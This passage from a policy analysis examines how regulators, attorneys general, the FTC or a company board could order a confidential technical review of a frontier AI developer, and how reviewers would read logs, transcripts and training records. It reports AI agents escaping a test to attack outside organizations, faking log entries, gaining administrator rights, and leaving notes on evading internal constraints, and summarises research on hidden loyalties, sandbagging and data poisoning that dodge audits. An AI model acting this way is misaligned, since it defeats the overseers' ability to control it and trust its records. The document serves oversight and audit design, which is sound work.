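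An employee's tip could lead to either step. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, and the Office can ask questions without first finding a breach. The EU's code of practice for these models also lists harmful manipulation of large populations as a systemic risk, the closest match in any of these laws to the employee's allegation. But the risk has to be at EU level, and the alleged campaign might be aimed only at American voters.

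The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. This fills the legal gap that sank its monitoring trustee at Microsoft, at least for AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, contains the detailed rules:

- Access can extend to source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and anything the developer's own employees can reach.
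- The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the experts look at.
- It can keep a standing list of experts and pick from it without a new selection procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- When judging independence, it must consider an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.
- It can use all of these powers before it opens formal proceedings.

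These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI, where the researchers could not search the company's systems or run the main model. The independence rule might be a problem for METR, which has had agreements with several developers this year, but the Commission only has to take such contracts into account.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model if an evaluation raises serious concerns. It can also make the developer's promises binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows temporary orders before formal proceedings begin, but only if there already appears to be a breach.

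The rules work less well when the accused run the company. A request for access must give reasons, and the developer's legal representatives have to respond to it, so the chief executive would probably find out immediately. The employee might be exposed later, because if the Commission reached preliminary findings, the developer's outside lawyers and experts could normally read the Commission's file. Under the regulation, anyone who volunteers documents agrees to this. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances.

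### Does the AI Act cover an unreleased model?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". Another exemption covers models that a developer makes and uses only for scientific research.

The Commission reads its powers broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with the software repository RubyGems. That position implies that some duties apply during testing.

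Others are less sure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers exist but the AI Office needs more resources and political support. In September, MLex (2026) reported that some lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether the Act needed updating to cover models in testing.

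The exemption creates a circular problem for the employee's allegation. Writing a real political campaign is not research, but the developer would say that the employee had seen a test and that the Act therefore did not apply. The reviewer would be there to find out whether it was a test. The developer could also argue that using a model only internally in California does not put it into service in Europe. The Commission's best reply might be that the unreleased model came from the same training run as one already on sale in Europe, which would make it a later version of a model the Act clearly covers.

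### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has begun to test its powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside organizations this year. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiry in October. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

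On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent information requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would force the dispute over the exemption to be addressed. The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92.

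This record is discouraging for anyone who needs an answer in weeks. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. METR published its findings 36 days later, but the Commission's requests came more than ten weeks after the disclosure, and it had still not opened formal proceedings after four and a half months. Staffing may be one reason. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission could presumably move faster in an emergency, and it had less reason to hurry in these cases because the incidents were already public.

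The record on secrecy is also mixed. The companies' answers have stayed largely private, but journalists learned of the inquiry and then of the plan to escalate it.

### The attorneys general of California and Delaware

OpenAI is unusual among frontier AI developers because a nonprofit controls it, and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring of OpenAI's for-profit business in return for commitments.

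The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, or more often if needed, and requires the company to provide timely information about its operations. A state court in San Francisco settles disputes. After receiving the employee's report, the attorney general could ask for a meeting within days, but the managers who attend might be the people the report accuses.

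The agreement also lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review certain major changes, such as a change of control of the company or a move of its headquarters out of California. This provision does not cover an investigation of how someone used a model.

California's older charity law may be more useful, and the attorney general gave up none of the powers it grants in the agreement. Section 12588 of the state's Government Code lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, and require people to testify under oath and produce records. No one has to prove wrongdoing first, so a tip could be enough. But the section lists things like books, papers and evidence of assets, so OpenAI could dispute whether it covers access logs. OpenAI would have an even stronger case against letting an outsider run a model.

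Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has already hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The review took more than a year, and OpenAI had reason to cooperate because it needed the state to accept the restructuring. An executive accused of misconduct would have less reason to cooperate. Neither state has comparable charity powers over Anthropic, Google or Meta.

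### The Federal Trade Commission and prosecutors

The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can act on a tip. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony without first going to court, but if a company refuses, it needs a judge to enforce the demand.

The FTC is already using these powers on AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

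The FTC must generally keep the documents it receives confidential, and it can hire outside experts to study them. It could probably obtain a developer's logs, but it has no obvious power to make the developer let an expert search its systems. A company that formally challenges an FTC demand normally puts the dispute on the public record.

The employee's allegation is an awkward fit for the FTC because a secret political campaign is not a business practice in the usual sense. The agency might have a case if the developer had publicly promised to keep its models out of elections, because breaking that promise could deceive customers.

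The FTC sends outsiders into companies, usually as part of a settlement. A 2012 consent order required Facebook to hire an independent assessor to report on its privacy programme every two years. The assessor, PwC, found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on many of its users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC now approves the assessor, who cannot rely mainly on what managers say. Both changes would also make sense for a reviewer of AI developers, but they came seven years after the first order.

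No federal agency has an established programme to send independent reviewers into AI developers after an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration to open an investigation with help from independent auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

If the official suspected a crime, prosecutors could use a grand jury to subpoena the logs in secret. They might suspect one here, because using a company's resources to support a federal candidate can violate campaign finance law. But the subpoena would normally go to the company, whose staff are usually free to talk about it. Using a grand jury would also mean starting a criminal investigation, which the official may not want to do based on a few screens an employee saw.

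The Federal Election Commission investigates campaign finance complaints in confidence, but a complaint has to be signed and sworn, and the commission must notify the accused within five days.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier AI developers, but none appears to let an official order a special review after a tip.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and could use ordinary subpoenas to investigate.

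The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, and must not pass a report on to any director or officer accused in it. That last rule exactly fits the employee's situation, but the law is about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a political campaign would not qualify.

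A developer can also face penalties for breaking its own published framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI wrote a separate framework in May to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. That framework largely covers models OpenAI has released, while the company's older, more demanding framework also covers models it uses internally. The framework with legal force is therefore least useful when an allegation concerns an unreleased model.

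New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the regulator that pursued Promontory, will oversee the law. The department knows a lot about outside reviewers, but it lacks the power over AI developers that licensing gives it over banks.

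Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. They could eventually make an emergency review faster, because an auditor would already know the developer's systems. But the audits follow a fixed schedule, and the logs might be gone by the next one.

### The developer's own board

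A board of directors could act faster than any government body. It can hire a reviewer the day it hears an allegation, order staff to hand over logs and weights, and keep the matter private. If the accused is a junior employee, a review ordered by the board is probably the best option.

A review ordered by the board is much weaker when the accused are the company's leaders. Directors get most of their information from management, often work closely with the chief executive, and have a duty to a company that would suffer if the allegation were true. They may also be reluctant to create a written record that prosecutors or shareholders could later demand.

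OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee partly addresses these problems. It belongs to the nonprofit's board and can stop a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two releases and met no resistance.

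The committee has limits, though. As of September, all the other nonprofit directors also sat on the for-profit company's board, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. One critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that view. But delaying a release is a much smaller step than investigating the chief executive, and the committee would need its own engineers to search the logs.

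OpenAI's board has already ordered one review involving its chief executive. In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but it published only a summary of the review.

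The finding may well have been correct, but outsiders could not check it, and Altman ran the company throughout the review. The episode also shows how hard it can be for a board to act against a chief executive whom the staff support.

A single director who doubted the others could also go to court. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a director can ask a court for access to company records relevant to the job. The court can decide such cases fairly quickly, but the director would be suing their own company, and the lawsuit would be difficult to keep quiet.

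### Comparing the routes

| Route | What can start it? | Outside experts? | Confidential? | Tried on an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Commission** (AI Act, Articles 91–93) | Doubts about compliance, or a systemic risk to the EU | Yes, with access up to employee level | Mostly, but news of the current inquiry leaked | Information requests only |
| **California attorney general** (2025 agreement and charity law) | Questions about whether OpenAI's nonprofit is serving its purpose | At OpenAI's expense only for major corporate changes | Possibly | For the restructuring |
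| **Delaware attorney general** (charity law) | Same concern, OpenAI only | Yes, in the restructuring review | Possibly | For the restructuring |
| **FTC** (FTC Act) | A possible unfair or deceptive business practice | To study documents; assessors inside the company come after a settlement | Documents yes, the investigation not always | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| **California's SB 53** | A suspected violation of the law | No provision for a special review | Partly | No special review |
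| **New York's RAISE Act** | A suspected violation, from 2027 | No provision for a special review | Unclear | Not yet in force |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | The calendar, from 2028 | Yes, yearly auditors | Unclear | Not yet in force |
| **The developer's board** | Any concern the directors take seriously | Yes, if the directors hire them | Yes | OpenAI, 2023–24, by a law firm |

As of December 2026, no available route can be relied on to produce a compulsory, confidential technical review within weeks. The European Commission comes closest. If it spent a week consulting the member states' board and another week appointing two members of the scientific panel and writing its decision, then gave the developer ten days to provide access, the experts could start after 24 days. But the Commission has never announced such an evaluation, and a developer could challenge in court whether the EU AI Act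 covers an unreleased model.

In the United States, the FTC or a grand jury could force the company to hand over the logs, and California could probably force OpenAI to hand over some records, but none of them has a ready way to put an independent technical reviewer inside the company. A board could do that within days if its directors were willing to investigate their own chief executive. If the directors were unwilling, an American official with the employee's report would have to ask the accused leaders to let a reviewer in.

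## How a confidential technical inspection would work

No court, regulator or company is known to have sent a technical reviewer into a frontier AI developer to check an accusation against its leaders. Any procedure for doing so is therefore a construction from the precedents. One that combines a monitor's work plan, a technical committee's access to systems and METR's experience at OpenAI would have seven steps:

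1. Preserve the records before the developer hears about the allegation.
2. Write a few narrow questions.
3. Sign the security and confidentiality terms.
4. Inspect the records and models on the developer's premises.
5. Interview staff in private.
6. Let the company answer.
7. Report to the appointing authority.

The official would need a law or agreement that allows the review, and a panel of reviewers who have already signed the standard forms, to avoid a delay like the one at Google.

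Suppose all this is in place and the employee comes forward on September 1. One of the screens the employee saw, on August 20, showed the unreleased model drafting fundraising emails for a Senate candidate.

### Before the developer knows

The official should start by making sure the records survive, ideally without alerting anyone under suspicion. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company may have useful records. Section 2703(f) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lets a government agency require such a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process. But the cloud company might not have any transcripts, and some developers run their own data centres.

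Records are safest if the developer already copies them to storage that no single executive can erase. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends tamper-proof logs as one defence against people, including insiders, who secretly interfere with AI systems.

Without such a copy, the official has to ask the developer to stop deleting records. The request should go to the developer's two security contacts shortly before the reviewers arrive. It should cover all internal use of every unreleased model since June, so that it doesn't single out one person or evening. It can leave out customers' conversations, which the reviewers don't need.

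METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how a delay in copying records can make them less reliable. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on July 20, twelve days after the first message. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they may have been able to edit or delete messages. METR thought this access was unlikely to have affected the records much, but could not rule it out. A chief executive who can order an engineer to delete a log could tamper with records even more easily.

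The official and the reviewers then agree on the questions. Four might be enough for this allegation:

1. Did anyone use the model between June 1 and September 1 to plan or write material for a real political campaign?
2. If so, who gave the instructions, and was the work part of a planned test?
3. Did anyone delete or alter records of this use?
4. Did anyone retrain a version of the model, or give it standing instructions, to favour the candidate or hide the work?

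The questions should cover every version of the model, including those the developer uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's best-known system and still miss another that is riskier. The reviewers should also be able to ask the official to add a fifth question if they find serious problems beyond the original accusation, as Promontory did at RBS.

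The standard forms already cover most of the terms, so the reviewers only have to sign those specific to the case. These might include a codename, a list of everyone who knows about the allegation, and a rule that model weights and transcripts never leave the building. The reviewers also need to search without the developer watching, so the access agreement could copy the European Commission's rule on switching off logging.

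### Reading the records

The reviewers should arrive on the day the developer learns about the review, with accounts that already work. If the developer won't let them search its systems directly, one of its engineers could type the searches while a reviewer watches. This is slower, and the engineer learns what the reviewers are looking for, but it is better than receiving files the developer has chosen.

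METR wants similar access for investigations of AI agents that misbehave. It asks to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The access logs are the best place to start checking the employee's allegation because they are quick to search. Suppose they show that the chief executive's account used the unreleased model on 23 evenings in July and August. This would be strong evidence of use but would not show why the model was used. The transcripts might then show that the model wrote 140 fundraising emails for the Senate candidate. Those emails could still have been part of a test, since a realistic test of political manipulation might name a real candidate.

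The reviewers could look for a test plan written before August 20 that describes this work. They could also compare the transcripts with what the campaign sent out. If a distinctive paragraph from an August 20 transcript appears in an email to voters on August 22, the work was probably not a test.

| Record | What it could prove | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Access logs** | Which account used which model, when and how much | Who was typing, especially on a shared account; the purpose; use of a copy outside the logging system |
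| **Transcripts** | What the user asked for and what the model wrote and did | Deleted or altered sessions; whether anyone used the text outside the company |
| **Standing instructions to the model** | Whether someone told it to favour a candidate, or described the work as a test | Instructions given during a conversation; a false "test" label |
| **Records of training jobs** | Who retrained a model, when and on what data | A job with a misleading name; a few harmful examples in a huge dataset |
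| **Saved model versions** | How the exact model behaves, and what changed since an earlier version | Behaviour that appears only in rare situations; a version someone has deleted |

Transcripts that look complete can have gaps or faked entries. At OpenAI, METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week. Some activity was missing because the agents' workspaces had reset and wiped recent history. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, usually as small experiments. An agent could appear to run one command while running another.

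The reviewers can look for missing transcripts by comparing the ones they have with records of computer use. If the computers running the model logged 900 hours of work in August and the transcripts account for only 700, someone has to explain the other 200. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of accounting technically challenging, and a small amount of misuse could fall within the normal margin of error. The method is therefore better at finding a large hidden project than a small job such as writing 140 emails, which takes a modern model very little time.

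### If someone altered the model

The employee has alleged that leaders used a model, and using a model normally leaves traces in the logs. A more careful leader might also have someone retrain the model to favour the candidate and to deny that it does. The reviewers would then have to find a behaviour that the model had been trained to hide.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a blind exercise on this problem. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

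One team's failure is weak evidence about access, because that team might have been unlucky or less skilled. Later work supports the value of training data more clearly than the value of weights. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They then had an AI investigator look for the behaviour with different tools.

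The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the suspect model, raised this to 58%. Tools that read a model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for the hardest group of models.

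These figures are generous in that a run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model by late 2026, and a stronger model or a human expert might do better. None of the tools let the investigator read the training data.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested something much closer to the allegation. They trained three small open models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician. The models did this only when a user already held suitable extreme views, and otherwise behaved normally. In situations that should trigger the behaviour, it appeared about 70% of the time.

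The researchers tried five standard ways of getting a model to reveal that it favoured a particular politician, such as asking it directly or writing the start of its answer for it. None worked when the tester did not know which politician it was, even if the tester knew what situation triggered the behaviour. When the tester did know, the best method worked 17% of the time. This is a good reason for the fourth question to name the candidate.

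Looking at the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger mixed their harmful examples with ordinary conversations, then had an AI model rate 100 conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven with the worst rating were harmful. When about one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the worst rating was. These are small samples, and other researchers have found ways to hide a message in innocent-looking data. A leader could also use very few examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of quite different sizes.

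Reviewers can also flag a harmless model by mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a team at the UK's AI Security Institute had to find which of five models were sandbagging, meaning hiding how capable they were. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless. After up to 160 hours of work, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging. The institute's other team had given those models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, the first team classified two of the five correctly.

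The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, and the harmless models were designed to be confusing. A developer's test for political manipulation could be just as confusing by accident.

Retraining a copy of a suspect model may still be useful. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, a November 2026 paper, describes a retraining method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed their hidden behaviour when prompted in the right way, so results might differ on harder cases.

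In a short review, the reviewers should therefore spend more time on the records of training jobs than on questioning the model. If someone retrained the model in July on a few thousand conversations about the candidate, the job record and the dataset would be better evidence of that than the model's answers. If the records are missing, often nobody will be able to answer the fourth question.

### Interviews and the company's answer

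The reviewers should talk first to the staff who test models for political manipulation. These staff know whether the emails were part of a test, and asking about their testing would not immediately reveal who is under suspicion. The reviewers should then talk to the engineers who maintain the logs, who can identify who used a shared account or explain why a day's records are missing, and leave the accused leaders until last.

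Staff should be able to bring their own lawyer but not the company's. News will spread inside the company after the first few interviews, so the reviewers should try to finish all of them within two days. By then the records should be safe, which limits the damage if someone warns the accused.

The company then gets a few days to respond. The reviewers show the relevant transcripts and logs to an independent director and the accused leaders, but withhold the employee's statement. If the chief executive says the emails were a test, the company should produce supporting records from before September 1, such as a test plan or a message asking for the work. An explanation without records might still be true, since people do run informal tests, but it should count for less.

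Letting the accused company explain its tests is slow and gives it a chance to invent a story. It is also the best protection against the kind of mistake the AI Security Institute's team made when it misjudged harmless models that could not explain their odd habits.

If the official and reviewers spent two days on preparation, seven on the inspection and interviews, three on the company's answer and three on writing, the official would have a report on September 16. This schedule is optimistic. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of an agent incident to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Looking for a hidden loyalty in the model could easily take longer than the rest of the review.

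### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are a useful comparison for judging how confident the official could be in such a report. Each level adds to the access provided at the one before.

| Level | Usual length | Access | Could it catch deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Sending requests to several versions of a model, seeing its reasoning, and switching off some safeguards; a few internal documents | No |
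| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months | Some access to the model's internal workings; samples of training data and logs; records of computing power; staff interviews in several departments | Not if it is sophisticated |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years | Full access to all models, including weights; training data; detailed logs; internal safety communications; authority to examine any system or decision | Most of it |
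| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems; checks on the hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Yes, with very few gaps |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels might cost several million dollars a year. In January they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

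These levels describe confidence in a whole company, but the official wants to know what a few people did with one model over three months. Reviewers could get AAL-3 access to the relevant records without spending years on everything else. An AAL-1 review would be about the right length, but it would accept most of the company's statements without checking them, which makes no sense when its leaders are the suspects.

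Even with AAL-3 access, a short review would fall well below AAL-4. Tamper-evident logs help only if the developer was already keeping them when the alleged misuse occurred. Without such logs, reviewers can report that they found no sign of deletion, but they can rarely show that nobody deleted anything.

### What a report does to the odds

A report should change the official's mind by an amount that depends on two rates. One is the detection rate d, the share of true allegations that the reviewers support. The other is the false alarm rate f, the share of false allegations that they support by mistake. If the chance that the allegation is true was p before the review, it becomes:

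- pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) after an adverse report
- p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)) after a clean one.

Nobody has measured these rates for reviews of AI developers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose officials receive 1,000 allegations, of which 50 are true. Reviewers wrongly support 10% of the false ones and, with full access, detect 70% of the true ones. They would write 130 adverse reports, 35 of them correct, so an adverse report raises the chance that an allegation is true from 5% to about 27%. They would also write 870 clean reports, including 15 on true allegations, so a clean report lowers that chance to about 1.7%.

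If the company chooses the evidence and detection falls to 20%, an adverse report raises the official's estimate from 5% to only about 9.5%, and a clean report barely lowers it, to about 4.5%.

| Chance before the review | Evidence | After an adverse report | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | Full access | 27% | 1.7% |
| **5%** | Chosen by the company | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| **30%** | Full access | 75% | 12.5% |
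| **30%** | Chosen by the company | 46% | 28% |

The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which the official can only guess. An official who started at 30% would still be above the earlier example's 10% threshold for acting publicly, even after a clean report from reviewers with full access. The official would need more evidence before closing the case, even though the reviewers had done their job well.

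The reviewers should describe how strong their evidence is and leave the official to judge the overall probability, because the official may know things they do not, such as whether the employee has made false reports before.

Reducing false alarms can do more to make an adverse report reliable than catching more true cases. With full access and a 5% starting chance of a problem, raising detection from 70% to 90% would increase the chance of a problem after an adverse report from 27% to 32%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% instead would increase it to 65%. Giving the company a few days to explain its tests could therefore be well worthwhile.

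A second review would also help. If another team had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, two adverse reports would raise the chance from 5% to about 72%. The true figure would be lower because both teams would read many of the same logs and could be misled by the same fake entry.

### Three possible answers

The reviewers should answer each question with "supported", "not supported" or "could not be determined". They should attach a statement of what access they asked for, what the developer refused or could not provide, and why. A report limited to yes-or-no answers would not show whether the reviewers had full access or saw only evidence the company had chosen.

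Reviewers would find an allegation "supported" if the records fit it clearly better than the company's explanation. This would not be a finding that anyone broke the law. They should find an allegation "not supported" only if they saw the records that would probably exist if it were true. If the company chose the evidence, the reviewers would have to write "could not be determined", even if everything they saw looked innocent.

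| Answer | Interim step it could justify |
|---|---|
| **Supported** | Keep the records frozen; suspend the accused leaders' access to unreleased models for a few weeks; order a second review; consider asking a court or prosecutors to act |
| **Not supported** | Close the question; let the developer delete records normally again after a set period; continue to protect the employee |
| **Could not be determined because the developer refused access** | Seek an order for the missing records; keep the others frozen; have someone outside the accused leaders' control copy new logs |
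| **Could not be determined because records were missing or unclear** | Copy new logs in the same way; schedule a short follow-up review |

In the example, even an adverse report based on full access left only a 27% chance that the allegation was true. The official should therefore choose steps that are easy to reverse over a public accusation, which is much harder to take back. For example, a chief executive can do without an unreleased model for three weeks, and the company can give staff another reason for the change.

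An undetermined answer can also be informative. Suppose that half of the true allegations end this way but only 20% of the false ones do, because guilty leaders are more likely to refuse access or destroy records. An allegation that started at 5% would then be about 12% likely to be true, which is still far from proof of guilt. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, and that someone should settle disputes about this fairly.

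The statement of access lets the official distinguish records the developer withheld from records it no longer has. If the developer refused to hand over the chief executive's transcripts from August 14 to 28 because of attorney-client privilege, the official could ask a judge or an independent lawyer to check whether the privilege applied. If the developer had routinely deleted those transcripts after 14 days, a court order could not recover them, and the official would do better to make sure the developer kept future transcripts.

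## The argument for review before a public finding, and the objections

The argument for sending a reviewer into an AI developer before anyone announces a finding has five premises:

1. Outsiders cannot judge some serious allegations.
2. If nobody has checked an allegation, accusing the company publicly and doing nothing are both costly.
3. A reviewer who promises confidentiality can see evidence that the public cannot.
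4. The people who can act on the reviewer's report will believe it.
5. The report can arrive while they still have time to act.

If all five are true, the official should order a confidential review before acting publicly. This conclusion follows only if the review also does less harm than it prevents, an assumption the list leaves out.

### Leaked documents and several witnesses

Evidence often gets out without a reviewer. In its own analysis of the July attack, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder. If the employee had copied a transcript that matched emails voters later received, the official might not need a reviewer either.

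But leaks usually reveal only part of what happened. Three people told Reuters about an OpenAI agent that had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around the company's internal constraints. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the July attack. Someone with the agents' transcripts would have had a much better chance of finding out.

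Several witnesses are less convincing if they all heard the story from the same person. Suppose an allegation starts out 5% likely to be true, and each independent witness is five times as likely to come forward if it is true than if it is false. Three such witnesses raise the chance that it is true to about 87%. If two of them are only repeating what the first one told them, the chance rises to only about 21%.

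Documents can be faked, and current AI models make convincing screenshots easy to produce. The first premise therefore holds mainly for allegations about why someone used a model, because a leaked page can show the text but not whether it was part of a test.

### The harm a search can do

A review is also a burden, and much of it falls on the company even if the company is innocent. Reviewers would read the transcripts of staff who had done nothing wrong, take engineers away from their work and get close to very valuable secrets. If a tip with little evidence were enough to start a review, a competitor or a resentful former employee could start one by sending an email.

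The official can limit the harm by starting with a one-day check. Reviewers could check whether the accounts and dates in the tip appear in the access logs, and continue only if they do. Suppose officials receive 100 tips, of which 5 are true, and the check passes all 5 true tips and 15 false ones. Only those 20 tips would lead to a full review. If the check costs $50,000 per tip and a full review costs $2 million each, the total cost falls from $200 million to $45 million. In practice, the check would miss some true tips, such as one about a leader who had used someone else's account.

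The False Claims Act, a US law that lets private people sue companies for defrauding the federal government, also discourages poorly supported claims. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* requires the whistleblower to give the government substantially all of their important evidence in writing. When the government stays out of the case and the company wins, a judge can make the whistleblower pay the company's legal fees if the suit was clearly frivolous.

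It would be reasonable to ask an employee of an AI developer for a written statement of the evidence. Threatening the employee with legal fees would probably be a mistake, since even a small risk of a large bill could silence honest people.

### Evidence that disappears

OpenAI declined to give two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, the logs of the July attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). By then, METR's researchers had examined transcripts of the attack under their agreement with the company. This supports the premise that a reviewer who promises confidentiality can see more than the public can.

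However, a reviewer can see only evidence that still exists, and the first request for access warns anyone who might want to destroy it. Gravestein (2026) reports in *The great misalignment* that fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relevant to the Hugging Face attack. A letter like that deters most companies from deleting records, because doing so afterwards could be a crime. But leaders who have already committed a serious crime might decide that deleting the records is less risky than keeping them.

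Most of the alternatives carry a greater risk that records will be destroyed. A public accusation warns everyone at once, and doing nothing gives the leaders as long as they want to destroy them. The official can leave less time for this by securing the records first. A surprise police search would give even less warning, but a judge would first have to find probable cause, which a few screens might not provide. The risk of destruction therefore justifies preserving records early, but not going public first.

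### False comfort and friendly officials

Some members of Congress did not consider METR's work at OpenAI sufficient. Representative Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" had worked under supervision and within narrow limits. Senator Blumenthal (2026) told OpenAI's chief executive that reports of restrictions on independent auditing were troubling.

Casar also pointed out that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis, which they had disclosed themselves. Disclosing a report's limits can therefore give critics a reason to discount it. The review still seems to have had some effect. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* described the attack as more serious than it had first appeared, and OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. But OpenAI had also done its own investigation, so METR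 may not deserve most of the credit.

In a confidential review, the official's opinion of the report matters more than the public's, and the main danger is that the official will trust a report that finds no wrongdoing too much. An official who wants the matter closed may read "not supported" as "innocent" and ignore later warnings. The report should therefore name the models, people and dates it covers. A September report about the summer would then be no reason to dismiss a new tip about October.

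An official allied with the accused leaders is harder to deal with. In the employee's case, the candidates might belong to the official's own party. The official could ask a few narrow questions, receive a clean report and use it to reassure anyone who raised the matter again. Secrecy would make this easier, because nobody else would know how narrow the questions were. Choosing the reviewers at random would not help if the official could ignore what they found.

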